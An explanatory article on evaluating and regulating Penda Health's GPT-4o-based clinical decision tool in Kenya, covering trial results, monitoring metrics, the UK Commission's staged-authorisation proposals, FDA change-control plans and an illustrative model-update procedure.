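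The error counts are also uncertain. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). Since the raters saw only the notes, some of the improvement may be in what clinicians wrote down rather than in what they did. The measured reduction in treatment errors was 21.5% with GPT-4.1 as an automated grader and 12.7% with the physicians. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians whose notes a language model checks may learn to write notes that language models rate highly.

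Patients' behaviour can be just as misleading. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%), presumably because they had got the medicines they wanted. A monitoring system that treated return visits and second opinions as signs of bad care would have rewarded unnecessary prescriptions.

Penda also collected 12 safety reports from its staff, including one death in each group. None described advice from AI Consult that had actively caused harm. The patient who died in the AI group was an infant with low oxygen, for whom the tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts did not appear reliably in the first weeks. In a test of GPT-4o alone, those alerts would have counted as a success.

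### The randomised trial that followed

A later trial directly measured whether patients did better. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the second version of the system. They enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the cases without knowing which group each was in.

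Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public reported this adjusted figure as a 23% decrease in treatment failures and did not mention that the raw count was slightly higher with the tool. The adjustment is reasonable because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others. But the result is weak evidence of benefit because its direction depends on the adjustment.

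The trial could not reliably detect a reduction in the failure rate smaller than a halving. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Penda sees just over 1,000 patients a day, so enrolling that many would take about four and a half months even if every patient took part. By then, the release of a successor to the base model would be much closer.

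No serious adverse event among the 4,693 patients appeared related to the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues warn against treating this as proof of equal safety. The true rate of such events could still be as high as about one in 1,600, which would mean about 250 a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits.

The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no role in the research. The trial is therefore more independent than the earlier study, although two of its authors hold stock options in Penda.

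Even this careful trial leaves doubt about which model version it used. The paper lists the "May 2025 release" of GPT-4o, but enrolment began in April. Either the model changed during the trial or the label is wrong. GPT-4o first came out in May 2024, so an error in the year seems more likely.

### What to monitor

*From model failure to system harm* uses the Kenyan results to argue that monitoring should separately track harmful advice, clinicians' adoption of it, and harm to patients. The 2024 review found 115 cases of harmful advice. Clinicians adopted the advice in 67 of them, and no patients were found to have been harmed. Recording only injuries would have missed all 115 cases, and a record of the advice alone would not have shown that clinicians rejected some of it.

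Penda measured its clinicians' response mainly by the share of visits in which the tool's last rating was still red. By the end of the 2025 study, this share had fallen to about 20% among clinicians who saw the tool's alerts. It stayed at about 40% in the comparison group, where the tool ran in "shadow mode" and checked the notes without showing its alerts.

This figure is useful for seeing whether clinicians act on warnings, but it is a poor way to monitor the model. If a new base model overlooked more dangers, it would raise fewer red alerts and the figure would improve. Physicians therefore also need to review visits that the tool approved. Physicians who did this for Korom and colleagues found diagnostic errors in 20.5% of visits that the tool had left green for diagnosis.

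### The UK Commission's recommendations

Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. The United Kingdom is considering a more active role. Its Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. The recommendations are advisory, and the government said it would respond later.

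The Commission proposes staged authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. A new model would first be used to treat patients under close supervision and tight limits, and would receive fuller authorisation once it had performed safely. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that early use could take place with healthcare providers that have shown they are ready.

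Monitoring would continue after authorisation for as long as the product was in use. Manufacturers would report more regularly on performance, including any decline, and the public could look up safety incidents for a particular device. The Commission also wants fines for manufacturers that break the law and improvements to the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and professionals report suspected side effects and faulty devices.

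Staged authorisation would probably catch obvious faults, such as alerts that don't appear. It is less likely to catch rare harms, since even Penda's trial of nearly 10,000 patients could not rule them out. If every new model version had to restart at the first stage, many would be obsolete before they were fully authorised. The Commission partly addresses this by asking the MHRA to let manufacturers agree future changes in advance, because the present rules make regular updates difficult.

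Neither the MHRA announcement nor HTN's account mentions separate rules for general-purpose models. The monitoring proposals apply to AI-enabled medical devices, and the Commission wants a clearer definition of which software counts as one. A tool like AI Consult is a much more obvious candidate than the chatbot that the man with bromide poisoning used. Patil and colleagues point out that patients often consult general chatbots directly, without any hospital's oversight. Unless the definition covers that use, the new monitoring would miss much of it.

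### The US approach

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a procedure for agreeing changes in advance. In its final guidance of December 2024 on "predetermined change control plans", the FDA asks a manufacturer to describe the changes it intends to make to an AI device, how it will test and introduce them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The UK Commission's proposal for planned changes is similar.

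US law also exempts some software for health professionals from device regulation. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify. But a product counts as a device only if it is intended for a medical purpose, and the developer of a general chatbot can argue that theirs is not.

### When the manufacturer doesn't control the base model

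A change plan works best when the manufacturer makes the changes. The manufacturer of a tool like AI Consult controls its instructions, alert colours and connection to the patient record. The base model's developer decides when to release a new version, alter a safety filter or withdraw an old model. The manufacturer is responsible to the regulator for the result, but can't describe in advance changes that the developer hasn't yet designed.

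AI Consult can run on any suitable model, so the model is easy to replace, but not necessarily safe to replace. Penda set the threshold for a red alert largely through written instructions and examples, which it adjusted by watching GPT-4o's responses. Another model could respond differently to the same instructions and interrupt clinicians so often that they ignored it. Speed also matters, and Penda's staff discovered only in live use that many simultaneous requests made the advice arrive too late.

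The Commission wants contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to set out each side's responsibilities. The manufacturer would also need a contract in which the base model's developer promises notice of changes and time to test them, but a small manufacturer may not have the bargaining power to get one.

### An illustrative response to an update

The following example uses invented numbers and does not describe a regulator's procedure. Suppose a developer announces that in 90 days it will withdraw the model behind a tool like AI Consult.

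In the automatic re-test, the tool's maker runs the old and new versions on 1,000 independent stored cases, with the same instructions. The old version makes severe errors in 60 cases and the new one in 52. The new version does better than the old one in 30 cases and worse in 22.

The maker decided beforehand to reject any version that might be more than 2 percentage points worse. The margin of error runs from 2.2 points better to 0.6 points worse, so the new version passes.

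A physician spends just under two hours reading the 22 cases that got worse. In three of them, the new version no longer raises a red alert for an infant with low oxygen, so the physician stops the release even though the average had improved. The maker adds an example to the instructions and reruns all 1,000 cases, because the new wording could cause errors elsewhere.

The corrected version then runs in shadow mode for a week, with its output hidden, on about 7,000 visits at Penda's volume. Patil and colleagues recommend such silent testing before high-risk uses go live. It would show whether the new version is fast enough and how often it would interrupt clinicians, without exposing patients to its advice.

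To decide whether to release a new version or roll it back, the maker gives it to a random half of the clinicians and keeps the rest on the old one. Waiting for differences in patients' recovery would take too long, so physicians review the advice given in a sample of visits. If 4% of visits normally contain harmful advice, reviewing about 550 visits in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 8%. At five minutes per visit, reviewing all 1,100 would take physicians about 92 hours.

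During the 90 days, the maker returns everyone to the old version if the harmful advice exceeds the limit. After that, it can only switch to another model it has already tested or turn the tool off. Turning the tool off removes the bad advice, but also the alerts that clinicians may have come to rely on.
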